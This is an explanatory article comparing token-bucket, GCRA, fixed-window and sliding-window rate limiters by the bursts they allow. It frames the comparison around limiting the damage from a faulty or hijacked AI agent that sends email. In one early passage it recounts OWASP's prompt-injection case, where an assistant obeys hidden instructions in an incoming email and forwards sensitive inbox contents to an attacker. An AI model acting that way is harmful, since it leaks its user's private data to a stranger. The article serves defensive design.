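# Token-bucket, sliding-window and concurrency limits and the bursts they permit

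## What does a rate limit promise, and how is a burst measured?

A rate limit caps how often a program may do something in a given period, such as 60 requests a minute or 1,000 emails a day. Web services use such caps so widely that *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) proposes a standard format in which servers can publish them. Two limits of 60 requests a minute can differ sixtyfold in how many requests they allow in the first instant. Anyone who wants to know how much damage a runaway program could do before a person stops it needs to know the size of that initial burst at least as much as the average rate.

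### Agents, calls and the units of counting

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tool calls. The developer gives the model a list of functions, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. The model replies with a function's name and inputs, and ordinary software runs the function and returns the result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this as a loop that repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Each pass through the loop is a turn. A simple question might take two or three turns, and a large job can chain dozens of calls.

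A single turn can also contain several calls. Claude models allow this by default, according to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, and the developer decides whether to run the calls at the same time or one after another. Anthropic suggests running tools with side effects in order. By default, its own agent software does this for tools that change files and lets read-only tools overlap, but a developer who connects a mail tool to a different product can still send twenty messages at once. The model may also write a short program that makes the calls. In an example from Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, one script makes 20 lookups to check 20 employees' expenses, and the model sees only the result. Each lookup still counts separately toward Anthropic's limits.

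One reply can set off many effects, so it helps to distinguish the units. An action is one operation with an effect in the world, such as sending an email or deleting a record. A request is one call to a service, whatever its size or effect, so a single request may cause no action at all or delete 500 records. Model tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies meter usage in both tokens and requests. In networking, "token" also means the unit that a token bucket, a common kind of limiter, accumulates and uses up, though "credit" is a clearer word for it.

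A limiter admits, delays or refuses requests. It counts them by a key, which can be an agent, a user, an API key (the secret string that identifies a customer's software to a service) or a whole organisation. Anthropic counts by organisation (*Rate limits*), and OpenAI counts by organisation and by project. All the agents that a company runs on one of these services therefore share an allowance, whereas a limit keyed to the agent gives each new agent its own. A request is in flight from when it starts until it finishes. Some limits cap the number of requests in flight and do not directly cap the number per minute.

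### Protecting a service and bounding an agent

Most limiters exist to protect a service from load. OpenAI says its limits are meant to stop malicious users from flooding the service, share access fairly and keep total demand within what its servers can handle. Polli and colleagues also put preventing overload and fair division first among the reasons for a quota, and mention charging for usage as another.

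A limit can also reduce the harm a faulty or hijacked agent does to other people. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a software security nonprofit, describes an assistant with access to a person's mailbox. Its job is to summarise incoming mail, but the plugin the developer chose can also send mail. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. A rate limit on the mail-sending interface would not prevent this, but OWASP notes that it would reduce the damage.

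The two aims conflict over bursts. An overloaded server recovers once its backlog clears, so its operator can let a customer who has been quiet for an hour send a sudden batch, and customers like the freedom. An email cannot be recalled once it has reached a stranger, so the mailbox owner cares most about how many messages leave before someone notices. A generous burst allowance raises that number.

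Anthropic's standard limits in December 2026 count calls to the model, and allow 1,000 to 13,000 requests a minute depending on the model and the customer's usage tier. They do not count the messages sent by a mail tool that the developer runs, because those go through another service. OpenAI's advice is closer to the mailbox owner's concern, since it recommends that developers set a daily, weekly or monthly cap for each of their users, with a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

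### Refusing and queueing

When a request exceeds the limit, the limiter can refuse it or delay it. On the web, a server usually refuses with HTTP status code 429, "Too Many Requests", which Nottingham and Fielding (2012) introduced in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*. The response may include a Retry-After header that gives the time to wait before trying again. The document leaves open how a server identifies the user and counts requests. It also allows a server under attack to drop connections without replying, because sending thousands of refusals uses resources too.

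Programs often resend refused requests, and OpenAI's official software libraries do so automatically. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, failed attempts count toward the per-minute limit, so a program that keeps resending can stay blocked for longer.

Queueing keeps the excess and releases it at the permitted pace. Network engineers distinguish policing, in which a device downgrades or discards traffic over the limit, from reshaping, in which the device delays that traffic until it conforms. Shenker (1997), in *Guaranteed Quality of Service*, an internet standard for traffic that cannot tolerate loss or late arrival, describes a reshaper as a limiter combined with a buffer, and points out that a reshaper with a full buffer is in effect policing as well. Both options exist for AI systems. Anthropic lets customers queue batch requests, up to 200,000 on its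 lowest standard tier and 500,000 on its highest. The small library ai-tool-guard, which limits an agent's tools, lets developers choose "reject" or "queue", with "reject" as the default.

When an agent misbehaves, whether the limiter refuses or queues excess requests affects more than delay. Suppose the agent tries to send 600 emails at once under a limit of 60 a minute. If the limiter refuses the excess, the permitted burst goes out and the rest are never sent unless the agent tries again. If it instead queues the emails and releases one a second, all 600 go out over ten minutes. The queue also keeps sending after someone shuts the agent down, unless they empty it too.

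### What "60 per minute" leaves open

Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second. A program that sends five requests at once could then have some refused, even with 55 requests left in its allowance for the minute. OpenAI gives the same warning about the same limit. But OpenAI's sample response headers show a limit of 60 requests, 59 remaining, and one second until the allowance is full again. These values fit a looser limit, in which a customer could use a reserve of 60 requests all at once and the reserve refills by one each second. "60 per minute" can fairly describe either arrangement.

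Polli and colleagues allow a client to slow down as it approaches the limit, or to use the whole quota and then wait. They note that long windows are riskier, because a client may, by chance or on purpose, use most of a large quota in a much shorter time. Their example is a quota of 10,000 units per 1,000 seconds, which averages ten units a second. If the server also reports that the full quota is available for the next ten seconds, a simple client could treat 1,000 units a second as acceptable.

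Polli and colleagues recommend adding a limit over a short window to the limit over a long one. They give 10 requests a second, 60 a minute and 1,000 an hour as a typical set for one user. A client can still send its 60 requests in about six seconds and then send nothing for the rest of the minute. If it keeps sending 60 a minute, it reaches the hourly limit after a little under 17 minutes.

### The envelope

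Comparing limits calls for a measure that does not depend on how the limiter works inside. Le Boudec and Thiran, in *Network Calculus*, a textbook on the theory of queues in the internet, supply one under the name of "arrival curve". Let R(t) be the number of requests that the limiter has admitted before time t. Drawn as a graph, R is a staircase that climbs by one step at each admission and never comes down. A function α is an arrival curve for R if

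R(t) − R(s) ≤ α(t − s) for every s and t with s ≤ t.

The left side is the number of requests admitted from time s up to, but not including, time t. The right side depends only on the interval's length, so the inequality covers every minute, including overlapping ones such as those starting at 12:00:00 and 12:00:37. It also applies to intervals of a tenth of a second or a day. Shenker's standard likewise holds traffic to its bound "over all time periods".

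The envelope of a limiter is the smallest α that holds for every pattern of requests clients could send. Its value for a vanishingly short interval is the burst, the number of requests that can get through almost at once. Over long intervals, α(t) divided by t approaches the sustained rate, which is the highest average the limiter allows. The shape in between depends on the rule. Le Boudec and Thiran note that a constant envelope, α(t) = b, means that no more than b requests may ever pass. They also show that a rule keeping requests at least T seconds apart corresponds to a staircase, α(t) = ⌈t/T⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. The same counts also give the number of requests in flight at time t, which is the number started by then minus the number finished.

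A short log shows why calendar minutes mislead. An agent may take four actions a minute, and the limiter admits eight actions at these times:

12:00:10, 12:00:50, 12:00:54, 12:00:58, 12:01:01, 12:01:05, 12:01:40, 12:01:59

Counting by calendar minute gives four actions in each of the minutes starting at 12:00 and 12:01, exactly the limit. But the limiter had admitted no actions before 12:00:10 and six by 12:01:10, so R(12:01:10) − R(12:00:10) = 6, and α(60 seconds) must be at least 6. The 20 seconds from 12:00:50 contain five actions, more than the nominal allowance for a whole minute. A log of this kind gives only a lower bound on the envelope, because the limiter might have admitted more actions under a different pattern of requests.

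A log satisfies a rule of the form "at most N in any w seconds" exactly when each timestamp is at least w seconds after the one N places before it. In the log above, the fifth action comes 51 seconds after the first, which breaks a limit of four in any 60 seconds.

### Sixty emails a minute

Suppose an agent sends email under a limit of 60 actions a minute. Each request sends one email, there is one agent with one key, the limiter refuses any excess, and the agent has been idle long enough to have its full allowance. We can compare limiter designs by three values of the envelope: the most emails the agent can send at once, in any 60 seconds, and in any hour. These values are given below for the two most straightforward readings of the limit.

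| Reading of "60 a minute" | At once | In any 60 seconds | In any hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one second between emails | 1 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Sixty at once, then none until 60 seconds after the batch | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |

An administrator who looked only at totals per minute or per hour could not tell these limiters apart. If someone stops the agent just under ten seconds after the first email, it has sent ten messages under the spacing rule and sixty under the batch rule. Over an unsupervised hour, either rule allows 3,600 emails. Some designs that advertise 60 requests a minute can also admit more than 60 in a 60-second stretch. A token bucket, which saves unused allowance as credits, can admit a full reserve at once and then keep admitting requests as the credits return.

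## How large a burst does a token bucket allow?

A token bucket admits at most b + rt requests in any t seconds, where b is the number of tokens the bucket can hold and r is the number it regains each second. The burst is b and the sustained rate is r. Operators set them separately, and an advertised limit of 60 requests a minute usually specifies only r.

### The algorithm

The limiter keeps a balance of credits for each key. Credits accumulate at a steady rate until the bucket is full, and each admitted request spends one or more of them. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, gives a common software version. It has two settings, b and r, and stores two numbers for each key: the balance and the time of the last update. When a request arrives, the limiter takes these steps:

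1. If the key is new, set its balance to b.
2. Multiply the time since the last update by r and add the result to the balance. If the balance now exceeds b, cut it to b.
3. Store the current time as the time of the last update.
4. If the balance covers the cost of the request, subtract the cost and admit the request.
5. Otherwise, refuse the request and leave the balance as it is.

The limiter doesn't have to run between requests, because step 2 calculates the refill from the clock. Guan puts the storage at 16 bytes per user, or 16 megabytes for a million users.

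*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online networking textbook, works through an example. A bucket holds four credits, starts full and regains one credit every three milliseconds. Requests arrive one millisecond apart, and each uses one credit. The bucket has 4 credits when the first request arrives, then 3⅓, 2⅔, 2 and 1⅓ for the next four. Only ⅔ of a credit is left for the sixth, so the limiter refuses it. A sender can exceed the refill rate until it has used up the reserve.

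The cap in step 2 limits the burst. Without it, an agent that earned one credit a second and sat idle for eight hours would save up 28,800 credits and could spend them all at once. Step 1 also allows bursts, because every new key starts with a full bucket. Guan's basic version keeps the balances in memory, so restarting the limiter would also refill every bucket.

### Deriving the envelope

If each request costs one credit and the balance never falls below zero, a token bucket admits at most b + rt requests in any interval of t seconds. The bucket holds at most b credits when the interval begins and gains at most rt more before it ends. A client that starts with a full bucket and sends as fast as it can will reach this bound to within a fraction of a credit. *Diffserv Informal Management Model* (Bernet, 2002), a guide to how routers classify and limit traffic, uses the same expression to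 define traffic that conforms to a token bucket.

The table applies the formula to the agent that sends email. The first and last buckets each regain 60 credits a minute, and the middle one regains 50.

| Bucket | At once | In 60 seconds | In an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 credits, one back every second | 60 | 120 | 3,660 |
| 10 credits, one back every 1.2 seconds | 10 | 60 | 3,010 |
| 1 credit, one back every second | 1 | 61 | 3,601 |

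The formula counts requests at both ends of the interval. The definition of the envelope excludes the final instant, which lowers each figure in the last two columns by one. The one-credit bucket then allows 60 emails in a minute and 3,600 in an hour, the same as a rule that keeps emails at least a second apart.

With 60 credits, the agent can send twice the advertised number in its worst minute, either by sending 60 emails at once and then one a second, or by sending 60, waiting a minute and sending another 60. An operator who wants no more than 60 emails in any minute has to choose b and r so that b + 60r is at most 60. The middle row meets that condition, but it allows fewer emails per hour.

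The size of the bucket matters more the sooner someone stops the agent. A 60-credit bucket always allows 59 more emails than a one-credit bucket with the same refill rate. After ten seconds the totals are 70 and 11, and after an hour they are 3,660 and 3,601. Shrinking the bucket therefore helps a lot if the mailbox owner has an alarm that works within seconds. If nobody looks for an hour, only a lower refill rate will make much difference.

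Real agents also take time to send each message. One that sends five emails a second spends credits five times as fast as they return, so it empties the 60-credit bucket in 15 seconds, after sending 75 emails. It then has to slow to one email a second.

### What providers publish

In describing the limits on its container service, Amazon Web Services calls the bucket's capacity, b, the burst rate and its refill rate, r, the sustained rate. It also defines the burst rate as the most requests allowed in any one second. That figure is slightly too low if credits return continuously, because a full bucket regains r credits during that second while the client spends the first b.

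In the documentation for its China regions, AWS lists a bucket capacity of 100 and a refill rate of 20 for calls that only read information from EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers. If the refill rate is per second, a customer can make 100 such calls at once, 120 within a second, 1,300 within a minute and 72,100 within an hour.

Anthropic's published limits are less complete. The company says it uses a token bucket and that capacity returns continuously "up to your maximum limit", which suggests a bucket as large as the per-minute allowance. But it also warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute might mean one a second, which suggests a much smaller bucket. On the lowest standard tier, Claude Opus 5.5 is limited to 4,000 requests a minute, so a full bucket would admit 4,000 requests at once if it held a minute's allowance, or about 67 if it held a second's.

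### Requests that cost more than one credit

Some limiters deduct credits according to a request's size or effects. They need a rule for when the bucket has some credits left but fewer than the request requires. Bernet describes two workable rules. A strict bucket refuses the request and keeps the credits. A loose bucket admits it and lets the balance go negative, and the client must wait for the refill to bring the balance above zero.

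Strict and loose buckets keep to the same average over time, but a loose bucket allows a larger burst. Suppose a bucket holds 60 credits and a request can use up to ten. With a loose bucket, a client can use 59 credits on small requests and then, with one left, make a request that uses ten, for a total of 69. If a single request could use 500, the total could reach 559. A strict bucket would stop the client at 60 in either case. It would never admit a request that needs more credits than the bucket can hold, so its capacity must be at least as large as the largest request that should ever succeed.

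### From Turner's counter to web services

Later writers credit the original idea to Jonathan Turner, who described it in "New directions in communications (or which way to the information age?)" in the October 1986 issue of *IEEE Communications Magazine*. In Turner's scheme, the network keeps a counter for each user sending on a connection. The counter goes up when the user sends a packet and comes down at regular intervals. The network discards any packet that pushes the counter over a threshold. The user specifies the threshold and the rate at which the counter falls, much as an operator now chooses b and r.

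Turner does not say that a discarded packet should leave the counter unchanged, and this makes a large difference to a program that keeps retrying. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the counter falls by one a second. An agent sends 60 emails at once and then tries two more every second. If refused attempts raise the counter, it climbs faster than it falls, and no further email gets through while the agent keeps trying. If refused attempts leave the counter unchanged, the agent sends one email a second after the first 60, or 3,660 in the first hour. The first rule is harsh on an honest client with a badly written retry loop, because after an hour of such retries the client would have to stay silent for about another hour before the limiter admitted anything.

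Telephone companies needed a precise version for Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM), which carries voice, video and data in 53-byte cells. ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, addressed this need in recommendation I.371, *Traffic Control and Congestion Control in B-ISDN*. The March 1993 edition has an annex of algorithms for monitoring a connection's peak cell rate. The later edition (ITU-T, 2004) devotes that annex to the generic cell rate algorithm, a token bucket that stores a single time.

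Internet packets vary in length, so the rule had to count bytes. The telephone companies' standards body, ITU-T (2002), made that change in recommendation Y.1221, which covers networks using the Internet Protocol. *MEF 41 Generic Token Bucket Algorithm* (2013), from the industry group Mplify Alliance, defines a general version that other standards can use to regulate resources besides bandwidth. Guan names Amazon API Gateway, which sits in front of web services, and the payments company Stripe as current users of token buckets.

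Networks could tolerate the burst because routers have memory. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* proves that a router forwarding such a flow at r or faster never has more than b waiting, apart from a packet it is already sending. The wait is at most about b/r. An engineer can therefore provide enough memory for the burst in advance, and the burst then causes only a short delay.

### Two things called a leaky bucket

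Engineers use the name "leaky bucket" for two mechanisms that allow very different bursts. One is a meter that is equivalent to a token bucket. Each admitted request adds water to a bucket that drains at a constant rate, and the limiter refuses any request that would make the bucket overflow. The water represents credits already used, so the empty space in the bucket equals the token bucket's balance.

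A draft annex circulated with ITU-T's *Communication on AAL Type 2 Resource Management* (2002) shows how to convert a water level, which its meter measures in seconds, into a credit balance. If the level is X and the bucket is full at L = b/r, the credit balance is (L − X) × r. The 60-credit email bucket is full at 60 seconds, and at a level of 45 seconds it has 15 credits left. The water-level and credit versions admit and refuse exactly the same requests.

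The other kind of leaky bucket is a queue that releases requests at even intervals, however many arrive together. In Bernet's example, a connection limited to 1.2 million bits a second might send one 1,500-byte packet every ten milliseconds. The queue's output has the same envelope as a token bucket that holds one credit.

A token bucket can also delay requests. Bernet adapts the same arithmetic to calculate when there will be enough credits for the next packet, and the limiter holds the packet until then. The limiter still releases the full burst immediately and delays only the excess. The next table shows what happens when an agent submits 100 emails at once, with a refill or release rate of one per second and no retries.

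| Limiter | Sent at once | Sent by 10 seconds | Last email leaves after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-credit bucket, refuses the excess | 60 | 60 | 0 seconds |
| 60-credit bucket, delays the excess | 60 | 70 | 40 seconds |
| Leaky bucket as a queue | 1 | 11 | 99 seconds |

If nobody intervenes, the queue and the delaying bucket both send all 100 emails. Someone who notices the problem after ten seconds can still cancel 89 of them by emptying the queue. With the delaying bucket, only 30 are left to cancel, and the refusing bucket has already sent all 60 that it admits. A customer can't tell which of these behaviours they will get from a product description that mentions only a "leaky bucket".

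### One stored time: the generic cell rate algorithm

The generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA) does the work of a token bucket with one stored number. Its settings are T, the ideal spacing between requests, and τ, the amount of time by which a request may be early. The limiter stores the theoretical arrival time, or tat, which is when the next request would be due if the client kept to the ideal spacing. For a request that arrives at time t:

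- if t < tat − τ, the request is too early, so the limiter refuses it and leaves tat unchanged;
- otherwise, the limiter admits it and sets tat to max(t, tat) + T.

A textbook example uses GCRA(10, 2), a spacing of ten time units with a tolerance of two. The third column below adds a token bucket's balance just before each request arrives, with b = 1.2 and r = 0.1.

| Request arrives at | Stored tat | Credits in the bucket | Decision |
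|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | admit |
| 10 | 10 | 1.2 | admit |
| 18 | 20 | 1.0 | admit |
| 28 | 30 | 1.0 | admit |
| 38 | 40 | 1.0 | admit |
| 48 | 50 | 1.0 | admit |
| 57 | 60 | 0.9 | refuse |

The request at 18 is two units early, which is just within the tolerance. The next three are also two units early, but they arrive at the full spacing of ten, so they use up no more of the tolerance. The request at 57 comes only nine units after the previous one, which makes it three units early. The limiter would have admitted it at 58.

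A client that sends a request late gains no burst allowance beyond the tolerance. If it makes requests at 0 and 10 and its next successful request arrives at 25, five units after tat, the limiter restarts the schedule from the late request by setting tat to 35, and the client loses the five units. A full token bucket likewise discards any further refill.

The two methods agree whenever

b = τ/T + 1 and r = 1/T.

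The variable tat is the time at which the bucket would next be full. If tat is in the future, the bucket is (tat − t)/T credits short of full. A request needs at least one credit, so the limiter can admit it only if b − (tat − t)/T ≥ 1. Substituting τ/T + 1 for b gives t ≥ tat − τ, which is the GCRA test. If tat has already passed, the bucket is full and both tests admit the request.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives the bucket size as (τ + 1)/T, which is correct only when T is 1. For GCRA(10, 2), the formula gives a bucket of 0.3 credits, which is too small to admit anything.

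In the email example, T is one second. A tolerance of 59 seconds reproduces the 60-credit bucket, and a tolerance of zero allows a burst of one. A reader might mistake "tolerance: 59 seconds" in a configuration file for a small allowance for network delays, although it permits 60 emails at once. But this form is useful when the limiter refuses a request, because tat − τ is the earliest time a retry can succeed, and the server can calculate the client's wait with a single subtraction.

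### Several buckets on one flow

A person who uses an agent to answer mail may want it to send dozens of replies in a working session. With a single bucket, that requires a large b or a fairly high r, and either one lets a faulty agent send more. Operators can reduce this conflict by applying two or more buckets to the same requests and admitting a request only if every bucket has a credit for it.

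Each bucket's bound still holds, so the lowest bound at any interval length is the one that counts:

α(t) = min(b₁ + r₁t, b₂ + r₂t, …)

Suppose one bucket holds 5 credits and regains one every 10 seconds, and another holds 60 credits and regains one every minute. In t seconds, at most 5 + t/10 credits can be used from the first and 60 + t/60 from the second. The combined limit for any t is the smaller of the two.

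| Bucket | At once | In 60 seconds | In 11 minutes | In an hour | In a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 credits, one back every 10 seconds | 5 | 11 | 71 | 365 | 8,645 |
| 60 credits, one back every minute | 60 | 61 | 71 | 120 | 1,500 |
| Both together | 5 | 11 | 71 | 120 | 1,500 |

The agent can send five emails at once and then one every ten seconds. After 11 minutes at this rate, it has sent 71 and both buckets are empty. The second bucket then limits it to one email a minute. Compared with the single 60-credit bucket that refills every second, this pair cuts the initial burst from 60 to 5 and the hourly total from 3,660 to 120. The agent can still answer a few dozen messages in ten minutes.

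*Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives a similar example with two buckets. One holds 1.5 credits and regains one every millisecond, and the other holds 6 and regains one every five milliseconds. The fastest sequence that satisfies both sends packets at 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 milliseconds. The larger bucket then has only a tenth of a credit left, so the next packet has to wait until 10 milliseconds, and later packets follow every five milliseconds. ATM also used two buckets for variable-rate connections. The internet's reservation standards, including Shenker's, also combine a peak rate with a lower sustained rate and a burst allowance.

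The limiter should check every bucket before it takes credits from any of them. If it takes a credit from the 60-credit bucket and then finds the 5-credit bucket empty, the refused request still uses up part of the longer-term allowance. The envelope remains valid because this mistake only makes the limiter stricter, but a client that retries often could lose much of its hourly allowance without getting a request through.

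Stacked buckets cannot reproduce every limit. On a graph, their combined envelope is a chain of straight lines, each less steep than the one before. The rule "sixty at once, then none until 60 seconds after the batch" allows 60 emails in any minute, then jumps to 120 once the interval is long enough to include a second batch. To permit these batches, a set of buckets must start with at least 60 credits and regain at least one a second on average over the minute. It then also lets an agent send 60 emails and continue at one a second, for a total of almost 120 within the minute. Smaller buckets prevent that but also block the regular batches of 60. To allow the batches and still hold every minute to 60, a limiter has to count the requests in a window of time.

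## How large a burst do fixed and sliding windows allow?

Under a limit of 60 requests a minute, a fixed-window counter can admit 120 almost at once. A sliding-window log, which stores the time of every request, admits at most 60 in any 60-second period, but it can admit all 60 at once. A sliding-window counter approximates the log using two counts per key. It allows about 60 at once and almost 120 within a minute.

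Telephone engineers knew about fixed and sliding windows before web services adopted them. In *Performance Characterizations of Traffic Monitoring, and Associated Control, Mechanisms*, Berger, Eckberg and colleagues (1990) called them the "jumping window" and the "moving window". They noted that the moving window is harder to build because it must store each cell's arrival time.

### The fixed-window counter

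A fixed-window limiter divides time into consecutive windows, such as calendar minutes. For each key it stores a count and the window to which the count belongs. Guan gives these steps:

1. Divide the current time by the window's length and round down to find the current window.
2. If the stored count belongs to an earlier window, reset it to zero.
3. If the count is below the limit, add one and admit the request.
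4. Otherwise, refuse the request.

The reset in step 2 makes the double burst possible. An agent that has been quiet since 12:00:00 can send 60 emails at 12:00:59.9 and another 60 at 12:01:00. Each calendar minute contains 60 emails, but all 120 go out within a tenth of a second. The tutorial *Build 5 Rate Limiters with Redis* (Johnston, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which a client limited to ten requests per ten seconds sends ten at second 9 and ten at second 11.

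An agent can produce this burst without aiming for the boundary. Suppose it has 200 emails ready at 12:00:58. It sends 60, gets a refusal, waits two seconds for the reset and sends 60 more.

No 60-second interval can contain more than 120. Berger and Whitt (1994), in *Asymptotics for Open-Loop Window Flow Control*, give a short proof. Any interval as long as one window fits inside two consecutive windows, so it contains at most twice as many requests as the busiest window. A slightly longer interval can touch three windows. With 60 emails at 12:00:59.9, 60 during the next minute and 60 at 12:02:00, the agent sends 180 in just over a minute. For an interval of t seconds, the envelope is

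α(t) = 60 × (⌈t/60⌉ + 1).

An hour can touch 61 calendar minutes, so its maximum is 3,660.

Some limiters start the window at a client's first request instead of at a fixed clock time. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the guide to the Python library limits, describes a window that opens with a request at 00:00:45 and closes at 00:01:45. A client can still send a burst of almost twice the limit by using one request to open the window. Under the 60-a-minute limit, it can send one email at 00:00:45, 59 just before 00:01:45 and 60 at the reset, so 119 go out almost at once.

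Wallace (2026), in *API throttling*, recommends fixed windows for billing and quotas that follow set accounting periods, where the total for the calendar month matters. Fixed windows are also a common default. For example, Apache APISIX's request-count limiter uses one unless the operator selects a sliding window, according to its *API Gateway Rate Limiting*.

### The sliding-window log

A sliding-window log has no reset. The limiter keeps a list of recent admission times for each key, and Johnston's version handles each request as follows:

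1. Delete every stored time that is at least 60 seconds old.
2. Count the times that remain.
3. If there are fewer than 60, store the current time and admit the request.
4. Otherwise, refuse the request and report when the oldest stored time will expire, which is the earliest a retry can succeed.

The guide to limits gives an example with a limit of ten requests a minute. A client sends one request at 00:00:10, two at 00:00:20, four at 00:00:30 and three at 00:00:50. At 00:01:11 the first request is 61 seconds old, so the limiter admits another. At 00:01:12 it refuses the next, because the tenth most recent request dates from 00:00:20 and is only 52 seconds old. Each admitted request counts against the limit for exactly one window.

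For 60 requests a minute, the log's envelope is

α(t) = 60 × ⌈t/60⌉.

That allows 60 at once, 60 in any minute and 3,600 in any hour. This design permits regular batches of 60 without exceeding 60 in any minute, which no set of token buckets can do.

The log prevents the extra burst at a window boundary, but an agent that has been idle can still send all 60 emails in the same millisecond. Johnston's comparison table lists the log's burst behaviour as "No bursts", which is true only of the boundary burst. Johnston's code handles requests from the same millisecond by attaching a random number to each stored time. Without it, the database would merge two such requests into one entry and undercount them.

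Long windows make the burst worse. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates for securing websites, used to enforce most of its limits by counting events over the past week. Frank (2025), in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*, reports that subscribers could use up a week's allowance in "just a few moments" by repeating one request. The limiter then locked them out for the rest of the week. In early 2022, Let's Encrypt changed one of these limits so that subscribers earned requests back gradually, which cut the wait to about 1.4 days. It later rebuilt the whole system around the generic cell rate algorithm.

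With that change, the weekly limit is no longer a firm ceiling. A bucket that holds a week's allowance and refills over a week can admit up to twice the allowance in seven days, whereas a log never admits more than the allowance. Frank counts the looser limit among the benefits for Let's Encrypt.

A bucket can also be much stricter than a log. Berger and Whitt report that a sliding window admits larger bursts than a leaky-bucket meter tuned to the same traffic. For example, if an agent normally sends one email a second, the strictest log that never blocks it allows 60 emails in any minute, while the strictest bucket with the same average rate holds a single credit. If the agent malfunctions after an idle minute, it can send 60 emails at once under the log but only one under the bucket.

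Some logs also record refused attempts. ClassDojo's *Better Rate Limiting With Redis Sorted Sets* (2015) describes one used to limit notifications to teachers' phones. With such a log, as with Turner's counter, an agent that retried twice a second under a limit of 60 a minute would send nothing after its first 60 emails until it slowed down. Johnston's version stores only admitted requests, so the same agent would send another 60 every minute.

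### The sliding-window counter

The sliding-window counter estimates what a log would show. It keeps one count for the current calendar minute and one for the minute before. Let p be the previous count, c the current count and e the number of seconds since the current minute began. Part of the previous minute still lies within the last 60 seconds, and the limiter assumes that the same share of its requests does too. In Johnston's code, it takes these steps:

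1. Read p and c.
2. Calculate the estimate, p × (1 − e/60) + c.
3. If the estimate is 60 or more, refuse the request and leave both counts unchanged.
4. Otherwise, add one to c and admit the request.

Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, built its limiter this way. Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* gives an example with a limit of 50 requests a minute. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one. The estimate for the past 60 seconds is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just below the limit.

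The estimate is accurate when the previous minute's requests were evenly spread. If they came at the end of the minute, the limiter discounts them too early. Suppose the agent is idle until 12:00:59.9 and then sends 60 emails. In the next minute the estimate is

60 × (1 − e/60) + c = 60 − e + c,

which is below 60 only when c is less than e. Johnston's code measures time in whole seconds. It refuses every request during the first second of the new minute, then admits one at 12:01:01, another at 12:01:02 and so on, up to the fifty-ninth at 12:01:59. The agent has sent 60 + 59 = 119 emails in less than 60 seconds.

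A limiter with a finer clock would admit one request immediately after the boundary and reach 120 requests. That is the maximum, because a 60-second interval overlaps at most two calendar minutes and each allows at most 60 requests. If the agent continues as fast as Johnston's code permits, later minutes alternate between 60 and 59 requests, and the most it can send in any hour is 3,630.

A sliding-window counter admits the second 60 emails gradually. Ten seconds after the burst, the agent has sent about 70 emails, the same as with a full 60-credit token bucket, whereas a fixed window could have admitted 120. Apache APISIX describes the counter as enforcing limits without boundary spikes. The counter does prevent two full batches in quick succession, but it can still admit more than 60 emails in a minute, so an operator who has promised to stay within that limit in any minute needs a sliding-window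 log.

The estimate can also be too strict. ClassDojo's *Even Better Rate Limiting* (2021), written when the company replaced its log with a counter, gives an example of each error for a limit of 100 requests a minute. In one, a user makes 100 requests in the first 15 seconds of a minute, then stops. Fifteen seconds into the next minute, a log would allow another 100 requests, but the counter allows only 25. In the other, the 100 requests come at the very end of a minute. About 16 seconds later, the counter again allows 25, although a log would allow none.

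ClassDojo suggests using shorter counting periods to reduce both errors. With half-minute periods, the limiter adds the current count, all of the previous count and a shrinking share of the count before that. The limiter then allows 50 requests in the first example and none in the second.

Half-minute periods barely change the worst-case total for a minute, though. After a burst of 60 at the end of one period, the limiter admits nothing for 30 seconds, then almost 60 more over the next 30, at about two a second. The total for the minute still approaches 120. But no 30-second interval can contain more than 60, so someone who notices the burst has half a minute to act before sending resumes.

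### How accurate the counter is on real traffic

Desgats reports the results of an analysis of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, which Cloudflare published in 2017:

- The counter wrongly admitted or refused 0.003% of requests, which is about 12,000.
- Its estimate of a source's rate differed from the true rate by 6% on average.
- It let through three sources that were over their limit, each by less than 15%.
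- It did not restrict any source that was under its limit.

These results are compatible with a worst case of twice the limit, because the errors depend on the traffic pattern. If a client sends ten requests a minute under a limit of 60, even an estimate of twice the true rate leads to the right decision. The counter makes mistakes when a client is close to its limit and its requests are bunched together. Desgats does not say how many of the 270,000 sources were ever in that position.

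Berger and Whitt also found this mathematically for random traffic with a constant average rate. When the windows are long and the observation period is much longer, the busiest fixed window and the busiest sliding window contain nearly the same amount of traffic. The factor of two applies when traffic clusters at a window boundary, either by chance or because someone times it that way.

A faulty agent may follow the bad pattern every time it runs, for example by reading documents for most of a minute and then sending all its emails in a batch. Sixty extra emails would have added only 0.000015 percentage points to Cloudflare's error rate, but they would have doubled the number of unwanted emails sent from the owner's mailbox. The 2017 figures are good evidence that the counter treats a website's visitors fairly, but weak evidence of the most damage a single agent could do.

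### Memory and processing costs

The sliding counter is appealing because it uses little memory. It stores two numbers per user, so at 8 bytes each it needs about 16 bytes. Guan estimates that a fixed window or a token bucket also takes 16 bytes per user, while a log takes 8 bytes for each request the limit permits. At 100 requests per window, a log for a million users takes 800 megabytes, compared with 16 megabytes for a fixed window or token bucket.

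Guan counts only the space taken by the timestamps themselves, and a real log needs more. Johnston's log stores text with each timestamp, and under a limit of 10,000 requests an hour it can hold 10,000 entries per client.

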